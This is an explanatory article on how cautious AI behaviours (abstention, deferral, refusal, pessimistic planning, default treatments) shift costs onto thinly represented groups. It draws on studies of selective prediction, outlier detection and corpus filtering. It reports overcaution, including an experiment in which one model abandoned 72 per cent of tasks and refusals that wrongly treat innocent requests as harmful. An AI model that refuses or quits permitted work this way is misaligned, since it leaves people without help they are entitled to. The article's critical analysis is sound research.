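# Who bears the cost when cautious AI systems meet unfamiliar users

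## What does caution mean in an AI system, and what can it cost a user?

Caution in an AI system is any rule that makes the system do less, or do something it rates as safer, when it is uncertain or detects possible harm. A medical classifier may return no diagnosis, a chatbot may decline a request, and a lender's model may pass an application to a member of staff. The user then gets the fallback: a refusal, a human decision, a delay or a default treatment. Engineers have studied such rules since the 1950s, and AI safety researchers recommend several of them as protection against irreversible mistakes. The fallback may not affect all users equally, however. AI systems learn from data that contain many examples of some people and few of others. A group with few examples is thinly represented, however large it is in the population. A language with tens of millions of speakers can be thinly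 represented if few of them write online.

Suppose a 22-year-old woman wants to enter a website for adults, and the site estimates her age from a camera image. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that such estimates have a mean error of 3.08 years in the records of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With errors of that size, a cut-off at 18 would let many children in, so a site can add a margin. Under one such rule, "Challenge 25", anyone who appears to be under 25 has to prove their age in some other way. The software may estimate the woman's age at exactly 22, but she will still have to show her passport. The margin protects children by making young adults take this extra step.

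### The forms of caution and the case for each

The oldest form of caution is abstention. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to name one, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also by Chow, set out the general relation between errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*. If the best available answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.1, it should answer only when *p* is at least 0.9.

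No rule makes fewer errors than Chow's for the same number of abstentions, provided that the probabilities are correct. But probabilities that a model estimates from data contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that separate thresholds for the different possible answers can then do better than Chow's single threshold. The practical argument for abstaining has changed little since. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of tumour diagnosis, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable judgement takes scientific expertise.

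Deferral means passing a doubtful case to a person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) address the problem that ordinary learning algorithms find out what works by trying more or less everything. This would be dangerous in a surgical robot, for example. In their model, an agent (a system that chooses one action after another) has some chance of avoiding irreparable harm in each round. Its score is the product of those chances, so one disastrous round ruins the score. The agent may ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, such an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can learn to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

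*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. Before acting, the agent measures how far its present situation is from the earlier ones in which the mentor showed it the action it is about to take. If even the nearest is beyond a set limit, the agent treats the situation as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those it has learned from, and asks for help.

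An AI agent with no mentor to ask can still quit the task. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks, such as moving money or granting someone access to a house. The instructions were innocent but left out something important. When the prompt included an order to quit if the model could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 3. A prompt that only gave the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17.

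When a system chooses among several actions, caution can take the form of pessimism, which means valuing each option by a low estimate of its worth, so that options with little data lose out. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), describes a robot whose designer taught it to prefer dirt paths to grass but never thought of lava. The robot's reward function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, therefore has no sensible value for lava. Because the training ground had no lava, a score that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignored it, so the robot treats both as possible versions of what the designer meant. It then plans for the worst of the versions it has sampled and avoids the lava.

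Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the idea to a much more general agent. The agent takes just enough of its most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty", and with enough pessimism the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This is attractive for safety because designers need not list the bad events in advance.

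A default is a treatment fixed beforehand for doubtful cases, such as a restricted account or a standard dose, so people can check it in advance. Even the lava robot needs one, because "worst case" only has meaning relative to a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the robot compares every plan with its starting position, it stays where it is when its estimates vary widely. If it compares plans with what it would have met in training, it tries to reproduce that, and this default worked best in their tests.

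Finally, a system can refuse a request, which is the form of caution that chatbot users know. Developers train a language model on sample requests and answers, and they include some refusals to keep the model from assisting with crimes, abuse or invasions of privacy. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined 256 examples from one such dataset and found that most of the answers containing a refusal began with a stock refusal phrase and then gave a reason.

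### Uncertainty about the answer, and suspicion of the request

Refusals of this last kind have little to do with whether the model can answer correctly. A system may hold back because of uncertainty about what is true or what to do, or because the request looks harmful. People often confuse these reasons because both can lead to the same apology.

Uncertainty about the answer can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more data of the same kind. For example, a lender faces aleatoric uncertainty about which of two applicants with identical records will lose a job next year. If an applicant's whole credit history is in a country whose records the model has never seen, the lender's uncertainty is largely epistemic. Thin representation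 in the data adds to epistemic uncertainty. Chow's rule does not distinguish between the two types, so a probability of 60 per cent leads to the same decision whether it is based on fifty thousand similar cases or on four.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts some 8,650 refusals from public training data into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" includes illegality, privacy and dangerous information. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing information, questions that make no sense, and formats the model does not handle. Suspicion of harm probably accounts for most chatbot refusals, and it has received most of the research. Von Recum and colleagues found that earlier classifications and test sets often left out the "cannot" cases.

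The two headings sometimes overlap. A request to a text-only model for a gory picture, for example, falls under both. When four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, all four chose the same single category in only 27 per cent of cases, partly because many of the replies gave no clear reason. The sample deliberately included odd cases, so agreement on everyday refusals is probably higher. Still, if trained annotators cannot tell why a model refused, users are unlikely to be able to.

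The distinction matters for underrepresented groups because the two triggers can go wrong in different ways. A model with few examples of a group may abstain more often because its estimates are poor. A harm filter can be confident and still wrong, for instance if a harmless word appeared mostly in hostile texts during training. It can also miss a dangerous request in a language it handles badly. Evidence that a system refuses too often for one reason is therefore not evidence that it refuses too often for the other.

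### What the proposals assume about the fallback

All of these proposals depend on a fallback that is available and safe and uses few resources, and their authors are fairly open about this. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write that "a mentor may not always be available". Their agent also needs a great deal of the mentor's time. The bound on the number of questions it asks grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that allows about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. Plaut and colleagues call the bound only barely better than one that grows in proportion to *T*, and expect that giving the agent some initial data would improve it a good deal.

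The promise that questions become rare is also only about the average over time. An agent that asks whenever a case is far from earlier ones will keep asking about unusual cases after it has nearly stopped asking about common ones. If each case is a person, the people least like earlier users will wait more than others.

Cohen and Hutter's safety guarantee covers what the agent does by itself, and extends to catastrophes in general only if the mentor can be relied on not to cause them. Standing still is a good fallback for a robot at the edge of a lava field, but a patient with a tumour is still in danger if a classifier abstains from identifying it. The simulated tools in the study by Bonagiri and colleagues include home security and traffic control, where stopping halfway could itself do damage.

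The assumption that abstaining does little harm is easiest to see in Chow's formula, where *d*, the harm of abstaining relative to a wrong answer, is the same for everybody. A clinic might set *d* at 0.1 because a specialist sits down the corridor, so the system answers only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. For a patient who faces a six-month wait, the true figure might be 0.4, and by Chow's reasoning the system should answer her at 60 per cent confidence. When its confidence is between 60 and 90 per cent, it therefore withholds an answer it should give her. The mathematics allows a designer to use different values of *d* for different users, but someone has to find out what those values are.

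### What the user pays

Caution most obviously hurts a user when the system gives no answer. Under the strictest prompt in the quitting experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72 per cent of its tasks. Its safety score more than doubled, while its helpfulness score barely fell, from 1.05 to 1.03. Helpfulness was already low, however, and Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have mishandled anyway. GPT-4o quit 58 per cent of the time, and its helpfulness fell further, from 1.16 to 0.85. Another language model assigned all these scores, the experiment involved no real users, and the averages don't show which users would have lost most.

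Deferring a decision delays the user, which matters more for a rent payment than for a film recommendation. A cautious default may also give the user worse service than usual. On Instagram, according to CaraComp's *Instagram Age Verification* (2026), an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager can end up with a private profile and limited messages, and may have to provide an identity document or a face scan to lift these restrictions. CaraComp sells face-recognition software and is a weak source for how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear enough. Asking for extra proof is itself a burden, because an adult mistaken for a child usually has to show identification and so give up more personal data, according to the same company's *Age Verification Failures* (2026). Someone without a passport or driving licence may be unable to prove their age.

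Insult is harder to measure. Unlike a reply that the model lacks the necessary information, a refusal on grounds of harm implies that the user has asked for something improper, which is false if the request was innocent.

People can also be harmed when a system's caution fails to engage. In the lava example, the robot's terrain classifier has only learned grass, dirt and target. It gives lava a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary score, and a robot that takes the score literally may drive straight in without any sign of doubt. A chatbot may likewise give a user a confident wrong answer. Several studies that von Recum and colleagues review found that a language model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has the relevant knowledge. The method of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues needs, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major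 open problem. When the harm filter fails, the user gets an unfiltered reply, which may injure the user or someone else.

A fair comparison between groups has to count both kinds of cost. The figures below are invented and show costs per 100 users, with a wrong answer counted as 1.

| Group | Held back | Answered wrongly | Total if a fallback costs 0.1 | Total if a fallback costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
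| A | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 13 |

An audit that counted only refusals would flag group B but not group C. Yet group C is by far the worst off when a fallback does users little harm. Group B becomes the worst off once a fallback is a little more than half as bad for users as an error.

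## Why is a system less certain about people it has seldom seen?

A learning system estimates what a group of people is like from examples, and estimates from few examples are less accurate. Suppose that 80 per cent of a certain kind of borrower repay their loans, and a lender estimates this figure from its own records. With 10,000 such borrowers on file, its estimate will typically be off by 0.4 percentage points. With 100, it will typically be off by 4 points. Statisticians call this typical error the standard error. It equals σ/√*n*, where σ measures how much individuals differ from one another and *n* is the number of examples. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many examples.

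The formula depends on the number of examples, not on the group's share of them, so a group that makes up 1 per cent of a billion records has enough data for a precise estimate. The share still matters because developers usually fit one model to everybody, and the fitting procedure lowers the average error over all records, to which a small group contributes little. Pooling the data helps the small group as long as it resembles the rest. If it does not, pooling can do more harm than having too little data. If the lender combines its 100 borrowers with 10,000 others, of whom 90 per cent repay, it gets an estimate of 89.9 per cent, with a standard error of only 0.3 points. For the small group that estimate is almost 10 points too high, a bias that the standard error does not measure.

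A system with little data about a group may report low confidence in its predictions about that group, or more confidence than the data justify. A rule that makes the system hold back when its confidence is low will apply only in the first case.

### How thin the data can be: African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammar, spoken by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 12 open pretraining corpora, the huge collections of text on which developers first train a language model. They used a classifier to count the documents that were more likely to be African American Language than anything else.

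The highest share was 0.18 per cent, in RedPajama-v2, a corpus with relatively little filtering. The lowest was 0.0009 per cent, in a corpus that keeps only educational pages. Deas and colleagues treated that corpus as a baseline because it was unlikely to contain much everyday speech. In C4, a widely used web corpus, the classifier found 280,604 such documents among 365 million, or about one in 1,300. If a model had to learn the variety from those documents alone, its error would be about 36 times the error for the corpus as a whole, according to the square-root rule. In practice the gap will be smaller, because the variety shares most of its words and much of its grammar with other English.

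Part of the shortage comes from filters. The makers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a block list, to keep offensive text out of the training data. According to Deas and colleagues, this cut the documents in African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37 per cent. The whole corpus shrank by about 8 per cent, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The block list was itself a cautious rule, and it helped create the shortage of data to which later cautious rules respond. The most common feature in the unfiltered documents, a missing "is" or "are" as in "he running", also became far rarer after filtering.

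Newer filters use models instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, which judge a text's language, toxicity or quality, and 13 gave lower scores on average to African American Language than to the English associated with white Americans. How many pages such scores remove from a finished corpus depends on where its makers set the cut-off. Most of the filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over tweets and song lyrics. But the web holds few such transcripts, and the researchers suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

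The counts are unreliable. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts and found recognisable features of the variety in fewer than half. They agreed with the classifier less often when it was more confident, finding the features in 45 per cent of texts to which it gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 per cent of those above 0.9. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The classifier was trained on tweets, so the C4 texts were unfamiliar material, and its confidence was misleading there. Among the C4 texts that had the features, the annotators thought that 51 per cent probably did not come from a native speaker. Some were posts by companies imitating the style.

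The number of documents therefore overstates how much a model can learn about the people who speak this way. Still, chatbots don't necessarily refuse these speakers more often. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models refused less often when the instruction was in dialect.

### What a noisy score does to one person

Economists have a simple model of how uncertainty affects individuals. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, trace it to Edmund Phelps, who used it in 1972 to explain why Black and white workers might earn different wages even if employers had no prejudice and the two groups were equally productive. In the model, an employer sees each worker's test score, which predicts productivity less precisely for one group than for the other. If the employer pays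 each worker according to the productivity it expects given the score, workers with the same high score get different wages depending on their group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating two people differently because of what the decision maker knows about their groups, without disliking either group.

Take two groups in which true quality has the same distribution, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each person's score equals true quality plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 in group A and 10 in group B. Assume also that quality and noise both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The best estimate of a person's quality is then

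expected quality = 50 + *w* × (score − 50), where *w* = 10² / (10² + noise²).

The weight *w* measures how far to trust the score. It is 100/125 = 0.8 for group A and 100/200 = 0.5 for group B. Someone who scores 70 therefore has an expected quality of 66 if they belong to A and 60 if they belong to B. The less reliable the score, the closer the estimate is to the group's average.

Some uncertainty remains after the score is known. The posterior standard deviation, which measures this uncertainty, is 10 × noise / √(10² + noise²), or 4.5 for A and 7.1 for B. A cautious decision maker might subtract one posterior standard deviation from each estimate to avoid being disappointed too often.

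| Score | Expected quality, A | Expected quality, B | After the deduction, A | After the deduction, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 60 | 61.5 | 52.9 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| 30 | 34 | 40 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

At a score of 70, the deduction widens A's lead over B from 6 points to 8.6. At 30, B leads by 6 points before the deduction, because a bad result on an unreliable test is weak evidence. The deduction is larger for B, so it cuts that lead to 3.4. It also lowers the score above which members of B do worse than members of A with the same score, from 50 to about 41.

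Of the two steps, only the deduction for uncertainty lowers the group's average. Falling back on the average lowers the estimates for B's strong candidates exactly as much as it raises them for the weak ones, so the mean estimate in both groups stays at 50. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that Phelps's model therefore explained unequal pay at a given score, but not lower average pay for a group. To explain lower average pay, they added an employer who dislikes risk and pays less when the estimate is less certain. In the example, the two groups are equally good, and B's average falls 2.6 points below A's only because of the deduction made out of caution.

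*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why estimates may be noisier for one group. The candidates' results may vary more in that group, or the decision maker may have had less practice, or less data, with it. The paper's example of the second is hiring a chief executive in France, where only one of the 40 top companies had a woman in the post between 2016 and 2020. More examples would reduce the uncertainty in such a case, so it is epistemic. If the test itself is unreliable for group B, larger training sets will not help, but more information about each person will. Averaging four independent tests of the same kind would bring B's noise down from 10 to 5 and remove the difference between the groups. This kind of unreliability occurs in mortgage lending, where credit scores are less informative about applicants with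 thin credit files.

### Who gets chosen

Decision makers usually compare a score with a cut-off. In both groups of the example, 15.9 per cent of people have a true quality of 60 or more. The share that decision makers would accept depends heavily on how they treat the noise.

| Accept a person if | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| the raw score is at least 60 | 18.6% | 24.0% |
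| expected quality is at least 60 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| expected quality minus the deduction is at least 60 | 5.3% | 0.8% |

A decision maker who ignores the noise picks too many people from the noisy group, because some of them pass the cutoff only by luck, while one who allows for the noise picks too few. Emelianov and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the groups differ only in noise and fewer than half of all candidates get a place. When more than half get a place, ignoring the noise leads to picking too few people from the noisy group, and allowing for it leads to picking too many.

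The last row combines two effects, because the deduction also makes the test harder for everyone. To separate them, suppose the groups are equally large and the decision maker lowers the cut-off until it accepts as many people as in the second row. It then accepts about 16 per cent of A and 5 per cent of B, which makes a member of A about three times as likely to be accepted as a member of B, compared with 1.7 times when the decision maker only allowed for noise.

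Emelianov and colleagues point out that a group about which the decision maker has little data will often be a minority, and that a decision maker who takes this into account will select too few of its members. But their model does not require the noisier group to be smaller, and fairness does not always lower quality in it. If the decision maker looks only at raw scores, a requirement to accept equal shares of both groups raises the mean quality of the accepted candidates, from 60.8 to 60.9 in the example, where the groups are equally large. The same requirement lowers the mean from 64.0 to 63.9 when the decision maker already makes the best use of the noise levels. Both changes are tiny compared with the differences in who gets in.

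The earlier version of the work adds a second round, in which the decision maker learns the true quality of everyone on a shortlist. Emelianov and colleagues found that equal shares on the shortlist improve the final choice if the shortlist is very long or only slightly longer than the number of places. At lengths in between, equal shares can make the final choice worse, though by much less than they improve it at other lengths.

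### Does the system notice that a person is unfamiliar?

The deduction for uncertainty assumed that the decision maker knows how noisy each group's scores are, but a neural network usually comes with no such information. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs moved further from the training data, predictions tended to drift towards one constant answer. For years, the common view had been that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often very confident and wrong.

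That constant is usually close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it is the proportion of each category in the training data. If a tenth of the training pictures show cars, the network will give a very strange picture about a 10 per cent chance of being a car. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on inputs such as noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a second, simpler model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the network's predictions came to the constant.

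Each layer of a network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by learned weights and adds learned constants. According to Kang and colleagues, the weights respond strongly to patterns that occurred in training. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal fades from layer to layer, and the added constants end up determining the output. The researchers measured this fading in several networks and proved a version of it for a simplified type.

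The drift resembles what happened to group B's scores, where weak evidence pulled the estimate towards the average. Whether it protects an unfamiliar person depends on what the average is. If 90 per cent of the borrowers in a credit model's training data repaid, its prediction for an applicant unlike any of them might drift towards 90 per cent, largely regardless of the applicant's own circumstances. A lender that approves anyone above 85 per cent would then grant the loan without any sign of doubt, while a lender that requires 95 per cent would turn the applicant down.

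Some of the networks in the study predicted a number together with a margin of error, and their margins widened on unfamiliar inputs. For an unusual face, an age estimator of this type would presumably predict something near the average age in its training data, with a wide margin. An estimator that returns only a number would predict much the same age, with no indication that the estimate was uncertain.

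Kang and colleagues also tested whether the drift could produce caution by itself. They set a task in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. One network learned to predict the points for each possible choice. With ten categories, a blind guess scores −3.5 points on average, so the constant answer for this network favours abstaining, and it did abstain more and more as the images became stranger. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because in its training the best choice was always to name the correct category.

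A designer can instead give a standard classifier a confidence threshold. In the same experiments, a classifier with a well-chosen threshold abstained at sensible times. But the researchers had adjusted its confidence using labelled examples of the unfamiliar images, and a developer lacks such examples for a thinly represented group.

The main experiments do not compare demographic groups, and most people from a rarely seen group are much closer to the training data than a photograph buried in noise. At that moderate distance, a network's signal may not have faded yet, so it may still respond to misleading patterns and make confident errors, a central problem for models that are supposed to abstain. The drift also has exceptions, such as images that someone has altered to fool the network, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when it will occur. It is therefore weak grounds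 for expecting a model to be less certain about an unfamiliar person.

### Who gets flagged as an outlier

A developer who doesn't trust the model's own confidence can add a separate detector that learns what ordinary data look like and flags unusual cases. A flag may send the case to a human or trigger a fraud investigation. But the detector can err in the opposite direction, by flagging people who are rare in the data even though nothing is wrong with them or with the model's prediction about them.

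Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) measured this in *FairOD* with a common type of detector, which compresses each record, tries to rebuild it, and flags the records it rebuilds badly as outliers. The detector did not use group membership as an input. In each dataset, the researchers made one group four times as large as the other and made exactly 5 per cent of each group true outliers, such as abusive tweets or clients behind on their payments. A fair and accurate detector would therefore have flagged both groups equally often.

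| Data | Smaller group | Flagged in larger group | Flagged in smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | African American dialect | 3.69% | 10.15% |
| Credit-card clients | aged 25 or under | 4.45% | 6.40% |
| Census records | women | 3.58% | 4.33% |
| Web advertisements | chosen at random | 2.86% | 3.18% |

The small difference between the groups of advertisements must be chance, because those groups were random. The gap for tweets is far larger. Only 5 per cent of the tweets in dialect were abusive, so more than half of the flags on them must have been false. The detector was also poor at finding abuse in this dataset. Given one abusive and one ordinary tweet from the same group, it ranked the abusive one as more unusual only 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was detecting unusual language much more than abuse. It did better on the credit data,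 at about 75 per cent, but still flagged younger clients more often.

In a simulation by Shekhar and colleagues, the smaller group's relative flag rate rose as its share of the data fell, which supports the idea that scarcity is the cause. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (Zhang and Davidson, 2020) also tested this idea, using a detector that learns to place normal examples close to a central point and flags whatever lands far away. Zhang and Davidson trained it on 20,000 celebrity photographs that the dataset's makers had labelled attractive, 16,000 of one sex and 4,000 of the other, then tested it on equal numbers of men and women. Of the 2,000 faces it flagged, 1,146 were men and 854 were women.

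When Zhang and Davidson cut the larger group down to 4,000 as well, the gap narrowed. But across their datasets, equal numbers generally helped only a little, and with handwritten digits from two different sources the gap grew. Another test used digits in their original colours and the same digits with the colours inverted. The detector trained on 6,000 of each but still flagged 1,041 of one kind and 743 of the other. Some patterns are evidently harder for a detector to treat as normal, however many examples it gets. The label "attractive" also complicates the results for the photographs, because it reflects the taste of whoever assigned it and may mean different things for men and women.

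An audit can also miss unequal flagging if it looks at one characteristic at a time. *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* (Davidson and Ravi, 2020) gives an example with eight people, four of whom a detector has flagged. Half of the flagged people are women and half are married, the same proportions as in the whole group. But the detector has flagged all the married men and all the unmarried women, and nobody else.

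To find such patterns, Davidson and Ravi search for a combination of characteristics that fits everyone the detector flagged but few of the people it passed. They tested five classic detectors on census data that included education, marital status, race and sex. For the worst detector, some combination fitted everyone flagged and only about 4 others for every 10 people flagged. For the best, the figure was about 6 others. They consider a detector unfair if a combination that fits everyone flagged fits fewer others than flagged people, so all five failed. They do not report which people the combinations picked out, so the result cannot show whether the smallest groups fared worst. It does show that a detector can pass a separate check on each characteristic and still single out people who share several. Those people are also harder to study, because each added characteristic leaves fewer examples.

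## Does letting a model abstain widen the gaps between groups?

Most systems that abstain answer only when the model's own confidence passes a threshold, a method called selective prediction. They have no separate detector for unusual people. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average, but the average can hide two kinds of loss for a particular group. Its members may get fewer answers than other people, or less accurate ones. A group can suffer either loss without the other, and reducing one can increase the other.

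### How a threshold works

A model that labels comments as toxic or harmless might give each label a probability, pick the more probable one, and use that probability as its confidence. If the developer sets the threshold at 0.9, the system withholds every answer with confidence below 0.9. Coverage is the share of cases that still get an answer, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. A developer can calculate both for everyone or for a single group.

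Whether abstention helps a group depends on its margin distribution, which is the spread of margins across the group's cases. A case's margin is the model's confidence in its answer, counted from zero for an even guess, and is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The model abstains when the margin is within a set distance of zero, whether positive or negative. Abstention therefore helps a group if most of its wrong answers have margins close to zero, but it cannot remove wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

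In the invented example below, a model answers 1,000 cases, of which 100 belong to a small group.

| | Small group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers without a threshold | 60 and 40 | 840 and 60 |
| Right and wrong answers with a threshold | 30 and 30 | 690 and 20 |
| Coverage with a threshold | 60% | 79% |
| Accuracy, without and with a threshold | 60%, then 50% | 93%, then 97% |

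The threshold withholds 40 answers from the small group, 30 of them right and 10 wrong. Because the withheld answers were more accurate than the group's answers as a whole, the group's accuracy falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy rises from 90 to 93.5 per cent, so a developer who checks only that figure would conclude that the threshold works.

### When abstention leaves a group with worse answers

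Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can widen the gaps between groups in real models. They used five datasets in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut, called a spurious correlation. In one, a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model meant to recognise hair colour may rely partly on sex. The researchers formed a group for each combination of the correct label and the misleading feature, then tracked the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

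| Data | Task | Group with the lowest accuracy | Share of training data | Its accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs (CelebA) | blond or not | blond men | 0.9% | falls |
| Bird photographs (Waterbirds) | waterbird or landbird | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | rises, then falls |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert-device) | fluid around the lung or not | fluid, but no support device | 4.9% | rises, then falls |
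| Online comments (CivilComments) | toxic or not | toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to the other | neutral pairs with a word such as "never" | over 0.7% | rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose in all five datasets. On the sentence pairs, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent when the model answered only half of all cases. The next worst group's rose from 77 to 95 per cent, so abstention helped both groups but widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On the celebrity photographs, more abstention made the answers about blond men less accurate, because the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident.

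Jones and colleagues found the same general pattern with two measures of confidence. The first was the model's output probability. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the model ten times with random parts of the network switched off and treats agreement between the runs as confidence. It gave slightly worse results.

A group that starts with more errors might also end with more, so the researchers needed a neutral standard for comparison. Their "group-agnostic reference" keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but selects them at random, regardless of group. In the invented example, the threshold keeps 720 of 900 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones. The reference would keep the same shares of the small group's answers, 80 per cent of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. That makes 48 right and 20 wrong, an accuracy of 71 per cent instead of 50.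 In all five datasets, the real system did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed or treated yet. Everyone in this group has fluid, so each wrong answer is a missed diagnosis. If the hospital sends only the uncertain cases to a radiologist, the radiologist won't see the cases that the model confidently missed. However, Jones and colleagues selected training images so that device and diagnosis matched 90 per cent of the time, a stronger link than in the original data.

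These groups are not always demographic. "Waterbirds on land" combines a label and a background, and even "blond men" excludes most men. In four of the datasets, the worst group was both the smallest and one for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer, so the experiments do not show the effect of scarcity alone. They are most relevant to people who are both rare in the data and unlike the pattern the model has learned.

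### Why confident errors matter more than the error rate alone

Jones and colleagues also proved a theorem about margin distributions that are symmetric and meet a technical condition on their left half, as the bell curve does. Raising the threshold steadily improves the model's accuracy if it is right at least half the time without abstaining, and steadily lowers it otherwise. In the second case, the group's margins centre below zero, so abstaining removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. This fits the result for blond men, for whom the model was wrong more than half the time before it could abstain.

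The figures below are for three imaginary groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same width but different centres. The same threshold applies to all three.

| Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage with it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 70% | 99% |
| 69% | 38% | 82% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstention narrows the gap between the upper two groups in percentage points, from 24 to 17, but widens it as a ratio. The error rate among the answers given falls by about 87 per cent in the better group but only 42 per cent in the worse, so a wrong answer goes from being under five times as likely in the worse group to about twenty times as likely. Someone deciding how much to trust an answer will care about the remaining error rate, while someone comparing how much each group benefits from the threshold may care more about the ratio. Jones and colleagues proved that when two groups'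 margins have the same bell-like shape and differ only in their centres, the worse group never does better than the group-agnostic reference.

Real confidence distributions are often lopsided, and when they are, abstaining can lower a group's accuracy even if the model is right about most of its members. In the bird photographs and X-rays, accuracy for the worst groups started above 50 per cent, but with a long tail of confident errors. A low confidence threshold removed some uncertain mistakes, but raising it further removed mostly correct answers.

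Another theoretical result shows a conflict between the two losses. Suppose the model errs four times as often on one group as on everyone else, but is right more than half the time on both. As the threshold starts to rise, the model must withhold answers from the worse group at least four times as often as from everyone else to match the group-agnostic reference. In simulations with bell-shaped margins, groups rarely met this condition. Members of a group that does meet it avoid a disproportionate share of the errors by getting fewer answers.

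The same conflict appears if a developer caps each group's error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that groups with higher error rates will then receive fewer answers. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes an algorithm that also lets the developer set each group's abstention rate.

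### Does training for equal accuracy solve the problem?

If abstention magnifies existing differences between groups, a developer could try to reduce them before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a training method that minimises the error measure for the worst-performing group instead of the average. The resulting models had much more similar accuracy across groups. When they abstained, the worst group's accuracy rose in every dataset at about the same rate as the group-agnostic reference, although it still fell slightly short in the bird and X-ray data.

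Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, which developers often lack. It also does not directly control the margin distributions, which determine how abstention affects each group. It trains for similar performance across groups when the model does not abstain, and in these experiments the margin distributions happened to become similar too. A model could be equally accurate for two groups and still make its mistakes with low confidence in one and high confidence in the other.

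Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, got a very different result with comments from the same source. Surana trained a small language model on 160,000 comments in three ways: the standard way, with extra weight for rare groups, and with group DRO. As expected, abstaining lowered the standard model's average error rate, from 5.35 per cent when it judged every comment to 0.75 per cent when it judged the 70 per cent about which it was most confident. With group DRO, the error rate rose as the model abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated which answers were right.

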